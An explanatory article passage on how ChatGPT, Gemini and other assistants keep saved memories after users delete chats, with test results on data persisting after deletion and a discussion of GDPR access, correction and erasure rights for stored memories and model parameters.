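Suppose Carla tells ChatGPT about a second fall, then decides she doesn't want Nina to know and deletes the chat. OpenAI confirms that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, because ChatGPT stores the two separately. ChatGPT could still mention the fall the following week, but Carla's carer could no longer check the conversation to see what she had said or when.

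If a user deletes only a saved memory, ChatGPT may still consult the chat it came from. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both, and to remove the information from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option deletes none of these and only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. Switching memory off doesn't delete the chats either, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user switches it back on.

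Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (July 2026) advises people to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it to personalise replies. However, Google's reviewers read some chats to improve its services, and the company keeps these for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes them. After someone deletes an email in a connected app, Gemini's replies may also take days to reflect the change.

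After Ellis told Gemini to delete the information about her two cats, it could no longer state how many she had, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats in her memory summary. A trace like this is useful after a correction, but it reveals the subject when someone wants something forgotten. If Nina learned from Gemini that Carla had removed something about a fall, she could guess what Carla had removed.

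Jarin and colleagues tested deletion more systematically. They deleted all chats and memories through the assistants' own settings, waited 48 hours, and asked about each attribute again. The table compares how often replies contained the planted value before and after deletion.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, memory intact | Ordinary chats, all deleted | Pasted text, memory intact | Pasted text, all deleted |
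|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

Deletion worked well for Claude and fairly well for Gemini. ChatGPT still gave more than half as many correct values as before, including details of a chronic illness and of a person's family history. Replika's rates after deletion were 13% and 18%. For Copilot, deletion removed almost nothing in one test and almost everything in the other. The tests used only two invented people, so it is hard to know whether this difference came from how the information was planted or from deletion failing on some accounts.

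Some of what ChatGPT revealed after two days might have been gone a month later. OpenAI warns that deletions may not take effect immediately, and when someone switches off ChatGPT's use of past chats, the company allows itself up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT had remembered from them. A second test after 30 days would have shown whether the information was gone. Still, a user who deletes a painful disclosure probably expects the assistant to stop repeating it sooner.

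### Legal rights over an entry and over a model

The GDPR gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them, to have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, to have the data erased. California's privacy law gives its residents similar rights. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, so a memory such as "Uses a stick" counts if it is in Carla's account. These rights therefore cover far more than the 28% of memories that contained a name or something similar.

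All three rights are fairly easy to apply to a stored entry. The company can export it, rewrite it or remove it, along with any copies and conclusions drawn from it. The data-donation studies show that the right of access works in practice, at least for ChatGPT's saved memories. Correction is harder when people disagree. An entry stating that Nina disputes where the lunch took place is about both women, and replacing it with Carla's version would misstate what Nina said.

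The rights are much harder to apply to a model's parameters. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator that fulfilling a request to correct or erase data in a model "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it. Methods for making a trained model forget information mostly hide it, as the unlearning experiments showed. Google's notice says users may have the right to have inaccurate personal data in Gemini's *responses* corrected. A company could do that by filtering the model's output, without changing what the model has learned.

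Carla's remarks could end up in both the assistant's memory and its training data. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns this off. According to Keverenge, Gemini's memory summary works only if a setting called Keep Activity is on. Google states in its notice that it also uses people's activity to train its AI models when this setting is on. So to read what Gemini remembers about her, Carla would have to let Google use her chats for training. Editing the summary afterward could not remove what a model had learned from them.

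Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies disclose everything about a user that can influence an assistant's future behaviour. They also want deletion to be functional, meaning that the assistant can no longer retrieve the information or use it in replies and actions. A regulator could test deletion from the outside much as the researchers did, by planting a detail, deleting it and asking for it in several ways. Checking that a company has disclosed everything is harder, because a regulator can discover omissions from the memory page by questioning the assistant but can't prove that the page is complete.
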